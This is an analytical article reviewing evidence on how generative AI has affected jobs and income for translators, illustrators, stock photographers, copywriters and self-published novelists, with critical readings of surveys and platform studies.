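If most of the fall took place over five years, the share shrank by about 4% a year. Understanding AI had expected job losses to take decades, giving older translators time to retire and younger ones time to switch careers. In an occupation where people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so retirements alone cannot absorb a decline of 4% a year, even if employers hire nobody.

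The five-year decline to mid-2026 began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed. Neural translation is a more plausible cause of the first losses, and the pandemic may have reduced interpreting work. If neural translation was the cause, losses among employed translators began about five years after the technology arrived, compared with a year or less for freelancers.

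The Financial Times also reports that typical wages for translators are now consistently below the US average for the first time. This could be partly because experienced, well-paid translators who refuse to do post-editing have left the profession.

These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper cites the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, which tracks projects on major platforms. New translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or nearly 30% a year. AI probably did not cause all of this fall, which is not measured against a comparison group, because freelance platforms were struggling in general by 2024. The fall is still several times faster than the decline among employees.

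*Europe's Language Services in Decline* (Volkova, 2025) also reports falling revenue and employment at European translation and interpretation companies.

### What translators report in Canada and Europe

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association of translators to take a survey in November and December 2025. Of these, 499 started it, 175 finished it, and at most 307 answered any one multiple-choice question. Many reported losing work and having clients who insisted on AI tools. Most of those who answered a question about post-editing agreed that their work was shifting toward it.

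Of 197 respondents, 58 (29.4%) said they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI translation, 52.8% said they were not, and the rest were undecided. If nobody else in the association was thinking of leaving, the true share would be 2%, so the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. Nearly half the respondents had more than 20 years of experience, and just over half were independent. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that independent translators may be more motivated to answer because AI puts them at greater risk.

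Surveys in other countries asked different questions, so comparisons are rough. In a French survey published in 2022, 57% of respondents refused post-editing work, and those who accepted it got about 20% of their business from it, which averages to about 9% across all respondents. In a British survey published in 2025, post-editing averaged 23.5% of translators' work. Almost two-thirds did less than a quarter of their work this way, and close to a fifth did more than half. Post-editing has probably spread since 2022, but in the British survey it was still a minority of the typical respondent's work. British translators who did more of it also felt less fairly paid.

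The European Language Industry Survey asks companies and individuals about the market every year. Bowker and Rodrigues report that translators said they were getting less work in the 2025 and 2026 editions. ELIA, a trade association of language companies, quotes the 2025 report's statement that "the balance between technology and human services is broken". In France, low rates and too little work were the main complaints of the 38% of translators who were dissatisfied in 2022, so these problems began before ChatGPT.

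Fewer people may now be able to enter the profession. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, 23 had become less willing or unwilling to do so. Trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients increasingly give to machines. Canada's Translation Bureau, a government agency and the country's main employer of translators, has announced it will lay off 25% of its workforce by 2030. Spread over five years, that would be a little under 6% a year, slightly faster than the recent fall in translators' share of American employment.

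### Legal, technical, game and literary translation

Average figures combine markets that AI affects differently. Barbara Leon, a legal translator in Spain, told Understanding AI in 2023 that ChatGPT would translate the English legal term "trust" as *confianza*, meaning confidence in someone, although Spanish has 20 or 30 ways to express the legal concept. Some of her documents need an expert translator's sign-off before a court or government agency will accept them. A better model can get the terminology right, but the sign-off will still be required until the authorities change their rules. Translators have much less protection from AI when legal texts need no sign-off, and the translator whose agencies halved their rates works partly on legal texts.

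Technical translation ranges from standard manuals to texts about new products with unfamiliar vocabulary. Standard texts are the kind of analytic work that lost transactions after Google Translate's neural upgrade. Understanding AI describes a translator specializing in outdoor sports who might translate installation instructions for mountain-bike forks, using terms a generalist would not know. Specialization offers some protection, and the lack of it is a concern in Quebec, where "generalist" was the most common answer when Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators about their fields.

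Video games often contain single words and short phrases with no context. To find out what one refers to, Eybert-Guillon may play the unreleased game or ask its developers. A software tool that receives only a list of these phrases lacks that information, however good its language model is. But developers could supply it, for example by attaching screenshots and notes, so this obstacle could disappear without a better model.

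There is little separate evidence on literary translation. In the closest findings, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal found that cultural and emotional tasks were less affected in 2016 and 2017, and the 2026 European survey reported more business in entertainment, arts and culture. Neither isolates books, and the first predates language models that can imitate a style. Creative content also does not guarantee a good rate. Subtitlers have to translate jokes and dialogue, yet *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* lists subtitling among the areas hit hardest. Agencies order subtitles in large quantities and control the workflow, so they can impose post-editing more easily than a client who chooses a translator for a particular book. The same paper describes a split market, in which low-value work is under threat while premium clients still want excellent translators.

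Interpreters translate speech, usually live, and a text tool cannot replace them at a hospital bedside or in a courtroom. Because American statistics count them together with translators, steady demand for interpreters can hide losses among translators. If interpreters made up half of the combined occupation at its peak and have kept their share of national employment since, a 20% fall in the combined group's share means translators' share has fallen by 40%.

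## Illustration and stock images

Illustrators had only a few months between the first generally available image generators and a flood of AI pictures in their market, whereas machine translation improved for years before it took much work from translators. Some of the best evidence comes from Pixiv, the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. Artists post there for free and use the attention to sell subscriptions, printed books and commissioned pictures.

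*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that by November 2022, the month after NovelAI launched its anime-style image generator, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. Fewer than 0.5% of the illustrators already on the site switched to posting mostly AI work, although this count misses anyone who used AI only for a first sketch. Newcomers uploaded about 90% of the AI pictures. Newcomers who posted AI illustrations averaged 15 posts a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

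### Illustrators and comic artists

A comic needs the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in panel after panel. NovelAI's generator was partly random, so the same request produced a different picture each time. Kim and colleagues show two pictures from one request that differ in the details of a guitar and the character's clothing. A comic reader would notice these differences, though they wouldn't matter in a single illustration. Comic artists therefore faced much less competition from AI than illustrators did. They make a good comparison group because Pixiv's seasons and fashions affected both.

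The researchers followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists until March 2023. The two groups' uploads had moved together in the months before NovelAI's launch. Afterward, illustrators' monthly uploads fell 10.1% relative to comic artists', and the gap varied between 5% and 18%. The estimate comes from a Poisson regression, which can include months with no uploads without the distortion that logarithms caused in several studies of freelance platforms.

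The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted about 12 or more pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least active half posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches or details.

The larger estimated drop in uploads among illustrators who were selling their work, 14.3% against 9.4% for the rest, is weak evidence that AI hurt professionals most. The 14.3% compares them with comic artists who were also selling, and those comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists. Compared with other illustrators, the sellers' uploads held up about 6% better. Sellers may have had more to advertise as fairs for self-published comics resumed after the pandemic.

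### Lost attention and crowded subjects

Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and the site records the time of each bookmark. After NovelAI's launch, illustrations made without AI received about 30% fewer new bookmarks a month relative to comics. The drop matters to artists' income because they have to attract viewers before they can sell them a subscription.

Crowding can explain a good part of this fall. If viewers had kept making the same number of bookmarks and AI pictures had attracted a share proportional to their number, each human illustration would have lost about 19% of its bookmarks relative to comics. The rest is harder to explain, since new AI pictures were less popular than new human ones, with 63 bookmarks a month against 75. Bookmarks for comics and illustrations had also diverged shortly before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics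 fair in August 2022. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Competition was also stronger in some subjects than in others. Most Pixiv art depicts characters from an existing franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, the researchers calculated

$$\text{AI invasion} = \frac{\text{AI illustrations per month after the launch}}{\text{all illustrations per month before it}}$$

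and compared the result with what happened to human artists. Take two franchises, one with no AI pictures and one where AI pictures equaled half the earlier volume. The fitted relationship implies that bookmarks per human illustration fell by an additional 45% in the second franchise, and uploads by an additional 7%. The relationship with uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075), but the one with bookmarks is very unlikely to be. A remaining doubt is that AI users chose their subjects. If they rushed to franchises that were briefly fashionable, interest in those might have faded anyway.

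Artists moved slightly away from subjects crowded with AI pictures. The 15% of illustrators whose descriptive tags overlapped most with those of AI pictures reduced their use of the most crowded tags from about 20% to 18%. Some of this drop could be a statistical artifact, because a group selected for using certain tags heavily will usually drift back toward the average. An artist can also drop the tag "black hair" and keep drawing the same character. The illustrators whose franchises had the most AI pictures also branched out to other franchises, which takes more effort than changing tags. For example, someone who drew only Pokémon might add characters from *Naruto*.

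### Whether comics are still protected

In 2022, the difficulty of keeping a generated character the same from scene to scene gave comics some protection, but later models have weakened it. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 image generators let users edit a picture over several rounds of conversation, which should make it easier to change the scene while keeping the character consistent.

Comic artists have also begun to report losing jobs to AI, according to a British survey described by Corrêa de Brito (2026) in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. Clients had also hired them to redraw or refine AI pictures, so some buyers still needed a person to finish the work. Their protection has clearly weakened, but the Pixiv data end in March 2023, so it is hard to say when that happened or how much comics work has gone.

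### Fewer uploads and less paid work

Posting a picture on Pixiv is unpaid, so the 10.1% fall in uploads doesn't directly measure displacement. It could overstate the loss of paid work if some illustrators were too busy with commissions to post, or understate it if those who lost commissions posted more often to find new customers.

Artists may also withhold pictures to keep AI companies from using them. According to Kim and colleagues, Peukert and co-authors found that photographers upload less when a site uses their pictures to train AI, and Lin found that digital artists post less when a platform introduces its own image generator. Earlier studies of this kind found declines of 21–38%, but they followed popular and productive artists, the group that also cut back most on Pixiv. British photographers showed 46% fewer pictures on their own websites in early 2026 than a year before, according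 to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Their professional association thinks the most likely reason is fear that AI companies will copy the pictures. Artists can react in these ways without having lost a customer, so uploads can fall before paid work does.

### A stock image site that admitted AI pictures

Sales are a better measure of displacement. Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock image sites. The site announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI pictures and began to do so six months later. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and artists get 33% of the net price, or about $1 per image on a $30 plan for ten images. The price is the same for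 every picture, so AI could not push it down, and any loss would appear in the number of pictures sold.

For legal reasons, the site still banned AI from pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 branded ones, such as "Starbucks". Sellers had to label AI pictures or risk losing their accounts. These are the changes for ordinary search terms relative to branded ones, converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients:

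| | First six months after the announcement | From the seventh month |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures, all | −11% | +119% |
| New pictures, human-made | −14% | −20% |
| Active sellers, all | −14% | +89% |
| Active sellers of human-made pictures | −16% | −22% |
| New pictures that sold, all | −11% | +48% |
| New pictures that sold, human-made | −13% | −32% |

(The paper's introduction gives the rise in pictures as 78% and the rise in sales as 39%, which are the coefficients read directly as percentages.)

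Sellers of human-made pictures began to leave the site before it accepted AI pictures. They may have expected the competition and stopped investing in new work. Buyers could also already make pictures themselves with DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, and those who did would have bought fewer ordinary pictures but still needed authentic pictures of brands. Either explanation fits the fall in sales during the first six months.

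In the later figures, buyers bought more pictures than before, but supply grew much faster, so each picture was less likely to sell. Before the announcement, 24% of new pictures under ordinary search terms sold. Afterward, the share of human-made pictures that sold under those terms fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to branded terms.

These estimates have two weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam know only whether a picture has sold at least once, so they can't measure repeat sales or what artists earned from older work. And if photographers responded to AI by taking more pictures of brands, the comparison group grew because of AI, which would exaggerate the loss. Goldberg and Lam got similar results from another comparison that gives more weight to branded terms whose pictures least resemble the ordinary ones.

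Buyers gained from a wider choice of pictures. Goldberg and Lam used an AI model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then measured how much these lists varied among new pictures under each search term. Variety grew by about 6% in their main estimate, though the paper's introduction gives an increase of 28–35%. Human-made pictures became about 4% less varied as sellers left.

Quality rose by about 1% on a narrow measure. The researchers trained a model on sales from before the change to predict which pictures would sell, so a "better" picture is one that resembles what buyers used to choose. Human-made pictures also improved slightly on this measure, probably because the weakest sellers were leaving.

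The site and the new AI sellers benefited from the growth, while sellers of human-made pictures lost as a group. Photographers of people did somewhat better than others. The number of human-made pictures fell by 17% in searches that mostly return people and by 23% in other searches. This may be partly because the site requires a signed release for any recognizable person, which an AI seller may struggle to provide. The smallest markets grew most, and AI images took over some of them almost completely. Photographers who had specialized in obscure subjects to avoid competition could therefore end up facing more of it. In translation, by contrast, specialists had more protection than generalists.

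### Surveys of illustrators and visual artists

Commissioned work leaves fewer public records than stock images, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, about a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. The society invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part and received 787 replies from people across all kinds of writing and illustration, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*. In the Association of Illustrators' surveys, the share was 32% in 2025 and 46% in 2026, when 549 people replied.

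These percentages will tend to rise even if AI takes jobs at a constant rate, because someone who has lost one job to AI can answer yes every year afterward. If the same people had replied in 2025 and 2026, the increase would mean that about a fifth of those not yet affected lost their first job to AI between the two surveys. The percentages also don't distinguish an illustrator who lost one book cover from one who lost most of their clients.

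The survey probably attracted people with losses to report. In its invitation to take part, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators told illustrators that some colleagues were already seeing reduced fees and shorter deadlines, and that the evidence would help inform decision-makers. Over half of the respondents said their income had fallen in the past year, whether or not AI was the cause.

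Corrêa de Brito reports that more than 60% of survey respondents had received a brief or mood board made with AI, and that clients had hired 36% to copy an AI picture. Such work resembles post-editing in translation, since the client has already chosen the composition and style and pays the illustrator to execute them.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They checked that respondents recruited online were professionals, for example by asking for a portfolio. Of the respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% reported no effect. Most (61%) said it had disrupted their job or business, and 90% saw fewer opportunities to earn.

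Jiang and colleagues checked portfolios to keep out impostors, but their sample may still not be representative. They recruited through their own contacts and social media, and 99% of respondents disliked generative AI. They acknowledge that people with strong or negative views may have been more likely to reply. The survey is better evidence about who pressures artists to use or avoid AI. Freelancers often had clients who discouraged it because of copyright, quality or reputation, while artists in formal employment were more likely to have managers who pushed it. One illustrator said publishers strongly enforced a ban but advertising clients were less strict.

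A Japanese survey found much smaller losses. About 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers said AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The loss was between 10% and 50% of income for 9.3% of respondents, and more than half for 2.7%. If everyone had earned the same and each loss fell in the middle of its range, the average loss across all respondents would be about 5%. Because the survey asked how much income people lost in a specific year, its results are easier to convert into money than those of a survey that asks whether AI has ever cost someone a job.

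Income surveys also show mixed results. *State of Illustration 2025*, a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, found that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist. More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field. If low-earning full-time illustrators took other jobs and became part-timers, the full-time median would rise even if nobody earned more from illustration.

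### Photographers' reported losses

Of about 600 photographers who replied to a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers in January 2026, 58% had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The association has about 3,000 members, so one in five replied. Even if no other member had lost work, almost 12% of all members would have.

The share had risen quickly before then. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* puts it at 30% in September 2024 and reports an increase of "21 per cent" over the next five months, which would make it 51% if this means percentage points. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that the share was already 58% in early 2025 and that the average loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900 per person over the following year. If both surveys reached similar photographers,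 losses were deepening among those already affected and had mostly stopped spreading to others.

Other figures from the survey are less reliable. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) says income is "down by 142%", which is impossible, because the 142% is actually the increase in the average reported loss. PetaPixel puts the total at £1,012 million, but £34,900 for each of 3,000 members comes to about £105 million, so the published total is probably ten times too high.

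PetaPixel also reports that respondents' income rose by 10% over the year. AI could still have displaced some of their work, since they may have lost some commissions and won better-paid ones, or they might have earned even more without AI. But the rise means that the £34,900 is photographers' estimate of what they would have earned, which is harder to know than what they did earn.

### Game and concept art

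Concept artists draw characters and places so that a game or film team can agree on a look before building anything. Their work should be vulnerable to AI, since a team may need dozens of rough ideas and discard most of them. Most British illustrators now receive AI mood boards, which serve part of the same purpose.

There is little evidence of actual job losses at game studios. Data from Pixiv show what happened to fan art of games, including Chinese ones such as *Genshin Impact*, in late 2022 and early 2023, but not whether the studios cut their own artists. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, one respondent who worked as an art director, concept artist and 3D artist said, "They fired me". Another, who does scientific illustration and concept art, said that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI. These accounts show that employers in related fields reacted very differently,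 but not how many jobs game studios cut, in China in 2023 or anywhere else.

### Buyers who pay for a human artist

Some buyers still pay specifically for human work. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people in a Chinese online community where customers order anime-style pictures, often of characters they invented. The members know about AI generators but pay more for pictures they believe a person drew, because they value the artist's effort and the conversation about the design.

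They take this seriously enough to gamble on it. A customer who suspects that an artist secretly used AI can challenge the artist to an *AI duidu*, or livestreamed drawing bet:

1. The two sides agree on terms and often deposit money with an intermediary. A stake can be two or three times the price of the commission.
2. The artist draws a new picture live, on a subject that the accuser chooses.
3. Community members vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture.
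4. The intermediary pays the winner.

A customer who cared only about the finished picture would have little reason to do this. But the interviews don't measure how much extra these customers pay, or how many others have left the community because an AI picture is good enough for them.

Other artists describe similar demand. An illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey said that the spread of AI art "just brought me more customers", and others reported that many conventions ban AI art from their sales areas. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, based on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, reports that some illustrators thrived partly because of AI, as visible brushstrokes came to command a premium. These accounts come from people who did well, so they can't show how common such success was.

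How much buyers prefer human work depends on what the picture is for. Buyers on the stock image site could see which pictures were AI-made and filter their searches accordingly, but sales of human-made pictures still fell by nearly a third. A blogger who needs a picture of a tennis ball has little reason to care who made it, while someone ordering a portrait of their own character as a birthday present might care a great deal.

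This reason to pay a person remains as image generators improve, but it becomes harder to tell who made a picture. In an experiment with 12,500 participants cited by Shen and colleagues, people told AI images from real ones with only about 62% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In other research they describe, participants preferred the AI pictures overall but gave lower ratings to those they believed AI had made. The premium therefore depends on whether the buyer believes the artist, and artists have to do extra work to be believed. Jiang and colleagues report that one artist now records the making of most pieces in case of a false accusation. Drawing live can show that an artist has the skill to make a disputed picture, but it can't prove that they made it without AI.

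## Copywriting and self-published books

Customers who order a portrait of their own character may care that a person drew it, but few businesses care who wrote their product descriptions. Copywriters, who write advertisements, web pages and other text for businesses, lose income when a client uses AI instead of hiring them. Self-published novelists can lose income even when no customer decides to replace them with AI. Cheap AI-written novels dilute the market by attracting some of the money that readers would have spent on other books.

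### The first copywriting assignments to go

Text generators first replaced short, routine assignments such as product descriptions, company pages and articles meant to rank well in web searches. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that AI puts most pressure on narrow, repetitive tasks that clients can describe clearly and compare easily. Consistent with this, posts for "About us" pages on one freelance platform fell by more than half relative to unaffected work.

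Such texts are also cheap to check, and an average one is often good enough. Suppose a shoe retailer pays a freelancer $15 per product description. An employee could instead give a chatbot the facts about the shoe and check the result in three minutes, at a cost of $2. If the freelancer's version would bring in an extra $5 of profit, the retailer is still $8 better off with AI. But if better writing would bring in an extra $50 of profit, as it might on the retailer's home page, the retailer is better off hiring the freelancer.

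A client can switch to AI while knowing that its work is worse. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a writer on his weblog who had lost "my biggest and best client" to ChatGPT by April 2023, within five months of its release. The client, a marketer who outsourced most of his writing, admitted that the AI's work was not nearly as good.

AI also makes it easier for a client's own staff to write. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which an AI assistant cut the time people needed for writing tasks by roughly 40% and helped less skilled workers most. At that speed, people can write about 67% more text per hour. A marketing manager who used to send press releases to a freelancer might now write them herself. Reimers and Waldfogel also cite research showing that checking can cancel out these savings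 when errors are expensive or hard to spot. That is less of a problem for a product description than for a report on a company's tax position.

### Editing AI drafts, and clients who come back

Some clients keep the writer but pay less, as translation agencies do with post-editing. Catrina Cowart, quoted by Willison in June 2024, called correcting AI text "tedious, horrible work" and said it paid next to nothing. The text contained made-up details in throwaway lines, where an editor could easily miss them. One of 12 copywriters whose accounts were collected by the journalist Brian Merchant had gone from running a promising business to editing AI drafts "at a steep discount" because clients thought most of the work was already done (Willison, 2025).

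Other clients have returned after trying AI, though not always for the same service. A Kenyan web developer told a researcher in 2024 that writing work had dropped at first. Most clients who tried AI then noticed problems with its quality, the developer said, and still needed a person to edit the text or write something more accurate. *After AI stole his clients, one Big Tech ghostwriter is using AI* (Lazzaro, 2026) profiles a writer who adopted the technology to win clients back. Neither account shows how many clients return or whether they pay the old price.

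Less evidence comes from the companies that buy the writing. Forrester, a research firm, reports that American marketing agencies use AI extensively for content creation, and that 61% treat it as a cost of doing business and earn little from it directly. These agencies may be sending less work to outside writers, but the figures could also reflect employees using AI for drafts they had always written themselves.

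### What copywriters report

In summer 2025, the ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters and the author Josh Bernoff surveyed 1,190 writing professionals. Nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). But 21% of advanced AI users reported increased demand.

Bernoff (2025), in *AI and the Writing Profession*, found that the heaviest users of AI saw it as a major boost to productivity, while non-users feared it. Writers who still have plenty of clients have more reason to invest in faster tools, and those whose clients are technology companies may both use AI more and have more work. The finding therefore doesn't show that learning to use AI protects a writer's income.

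ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) found that 74% of 573 British copywriters used generative AI. 35% said a client, colleague or employer required them to, nearly twice the share a year earlier. Yet the median freelance day rate was £440, up 10% in two years. ProCopywriters attributes the rise to clients paying more for strategy.

The median can also rise because the cheapest writers leave. Product descriptions and search articles probably provided much of their work, so some of the increase in Britain could have come about this way.

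A writer with a high day rate can also have a modest income if they get few days of paid work. Freelancers' median income was £33,000, which someone charging £440 a day could earn in 75 days. That isn't an estimate of the usual number of paid days, because many freelancers work part-time or charge by the project. Employed copywriters had a median income of £48,000, and only 5% were considering going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier surveys. Freelancing used to be the usual next step for dissatisfied employees, so the drop is a sign that they now expect less work or less security as freelancers.

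### Kenyan writers with foreign clients

Many freelance writers live in countries with low wages and sell to clients abroad. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them in 2024. Latif also built a model of how AI would affect four kinds of freelance work. GPT-4 rated each task on five characteristics, such as how much it depends on context and how much relevant data AI has, and Latif checked and adjusted the ratings. The model turned them into a vulnerability score, from −1 for the greatest possible benefit to workers to 1 for the greatest possible harm. The survey asked how worried workers were about losing work to AI, from 0 for not at all to 4 for extremely:

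| Work | Vulnerability score | Average worry |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The model rated writers as the safest group, but they were the most worried. Part of the reason for their low score is that the model counts help with unpaid work as a benefit. Freelance writers spend about 35% of their effort on unpaid tasks such as applying for jobs and updating portfolios, which AI can speed up. The model gives writers' paid work a score of 0.32 and their unpaid work −0.45, so the total is

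$$0.65 \times 0.32 - 0.35 \times 0.45 \approx 0.05$$

But faster applications don't bring in money if clients have stopped posting jobs. They may even make it harder to get work, since competitors can apply for more jobs too.

The model's vulnerability scores for the writing itself also seem wrong, at only 0.09 for drafting and 0.90 for proofreading. On the large freelance platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, posts for blog content fell by a fifth relative to unaffected work, while editing showed no significant decline. The drafting score is low partly because the model gives drafting 4 out of 10 for the data available to AI, which is hard to justify for systems trained on enormous amounts of text.

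The writers' worries therefore match the platform records better than the model does. However, the survey was small, and its averages include only 41 people's answers. Latif recruited freelancers partly through other freelancers, so the sample may not be typical. One interviewed writer was not concerned about AI and planned to move on to something else if it replaced part of the work.

Latif argues that low wages can delay automation because replacing low-paid workers saves little. This makes sense for a customer service system that is expensive to set up. Low wages protect writers much less, because a foreign client can generate an article for almost nothing without installing anything.

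### How dilution lowers authors' income

Self-published novelists sell to thousands of readers, mostly through Amazon, and no single reader can take away much of their income, but dilution can.

Suppose readers spend $1 million a month on 1,000 novels, an average of $1,000 each. Another 1,000 novels then arrive, all written with AI. Total spending rises to $1.1 million, and the AI novels take 20% of it:

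| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Average per novel, all novels | $1,000 | $550 |
| Average per human-written novel | $1,000 | $880 |

The overall average falls by 45%, but human authors lose only 12%. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how much AI has cost them, because it drops whenever poorly selling books join the market. If the new novels had raised total spending to $1.25 million, human authors would have lost nothing.

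Authors often can't tell that dilution is happening. A client may tell a copywriter that ChatGPT now does the job, but a novelist sees only that fewer copies sold. Surveys are therefore a poor way to measure these losses. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors in which 45% used AI and 48% neither used it nor planned to. The survey measures how widely authors used AI, but estimating AI's effect on their income requires sales data.

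### AI text in self-published novels

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Its data include daily sales until June 2026, from a major publisher's records, and the full text of every book.

None of the books came with a disclosure about AI use, so the study relied on Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram divided each chapter into passages and labeled each one. The researchers counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its passages as anything other than human-written, and as having no AI text if it flagged none. An author may have written a flagged passage and then used AI to polish it, so a book with substantial AI text may not be entirely AI-written.

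Pangram's published tests found a false alarm rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a human-written novel, about 8% of such novels would have at least one passage flagged by mistake and lose their "no AI text" label. Almost none would have 25% of their passages flagged, so false alarms probably have little effect on the figures for substantial AI text. Those figures would still exclude AI text that an author had disguised well enough to fool the detector.

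Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11.3% of revenue in their first 90 days on sale, including preorders. On average, they earned about half as much as books with no AI text. But their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. One of these books sold 80,431 copies for $643,000 in a year.

An author can also profit by publishing many books that each sell few copies. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. In the study, 385 authors kept publishing books with substantial AI text after their first such book, and 287 of them released more books a month than before.

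### Whether human authors earned less

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by 54%. Much of this drop comes from how they built the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. Every book in it was new in the first quarter, but by early 2026 it also included three years of older books, most of which were probably past their best sales.

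This would reduce revenue per novel even in a market without AI. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 novels earn $100,000, and in the thirteenth, 1,300 novels earn $220,000. The number of novels with sales grows 13-fold but revenue grows only 2.2-fold, even though new novels earn as much as before.

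Chakrabarty and colleagues' other comparison avoids this problem by measuring every book over the same 90-day launch period. Among books with no AI text, average revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. An influx of poorly selling AI books can't directly lower this average, because it excludes them. The average rose by 35% in the remaining genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

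This pattern fits dilution but doesn't prove it. Fantasy could have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI, and eight genres are too few to rule that out. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, including for books with no AI text, before falling in 2025. AI books were spreading the whole time, so revenue would more likely have fallen throughout if AI had been the only influence.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales positions where AI text was rarest, and about 63% where it was most common. Some of this difference would appear even if human authors sold no fewer copies, because when more of the books on sale contain AI text, more of the bestsellers will too.

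Subscriptions could make dilution worse. Readers pay a fixed monthly fee for Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, so a new book can take reading time from other books without bringing in more money. Books with no AI text had a lead in revenue share that was 8.4 percentage points smaller in the genres that rely most on the service than in those that rely on it least. But the data don't separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases, so it is unclear whether subscriptions caused this difference.

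The question also matters in court, because American judges have considered dilution as possible evidence against AI companies that train on copyrighted books. The publisher that supplied the sales data has an interest in that argument, and outside researchers can't check the data because the agreement with the publisher forbids releasing them.

### Evidence that established authors kept publishing

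Reimers and Waldfogel studied Amazon e-books of every kind, including nonfiction and books from traditional publishers. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Pangram detected AI-generated text in the first 1,000 words of 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The number of new travel books grew ninefold.

The number of new books released rose sharply between 2020 and 2024, but copyright registrations in the United States barely changed, probably because many self-published authors never register their books.

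Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, after adjusting for how long each book had been available. They used the number of ratings as a proxy for sales.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT. These authors have released more books since 2024, and the number of ratings per human-written book has stayed about the same. In the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they report that established authors' output without AI was stable, so the additional books must have come from authors using it.

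This contradicts Chakrabarty and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Authors can publish more books while earning less from each, and some may publish more for that reason. The studies also measure different things in different markets. Ratings don't show the price a reader paid, and self-published romance could suffer even if medical textbooks don't.

A stable average can also hide losses, because less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI. Suppose one author's books get 100 ratings each and another's get 20, for an average of 60. If the second author starts using AI and the first author's ratings fall to 60, the average for human-written books is still 60, even though the remaining author's ratings have fallen by 40%. Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding is harder to explain this way, because average revenue in the group with no AI text fell in most genres, and it should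 have risen if weaker authors were leaving.

Readers gained a little from the wider choice. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the value readers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. In January 2026, before they used AI detection to separate AI books from the rest, they had published a long-run estimate of a quarter to a half.

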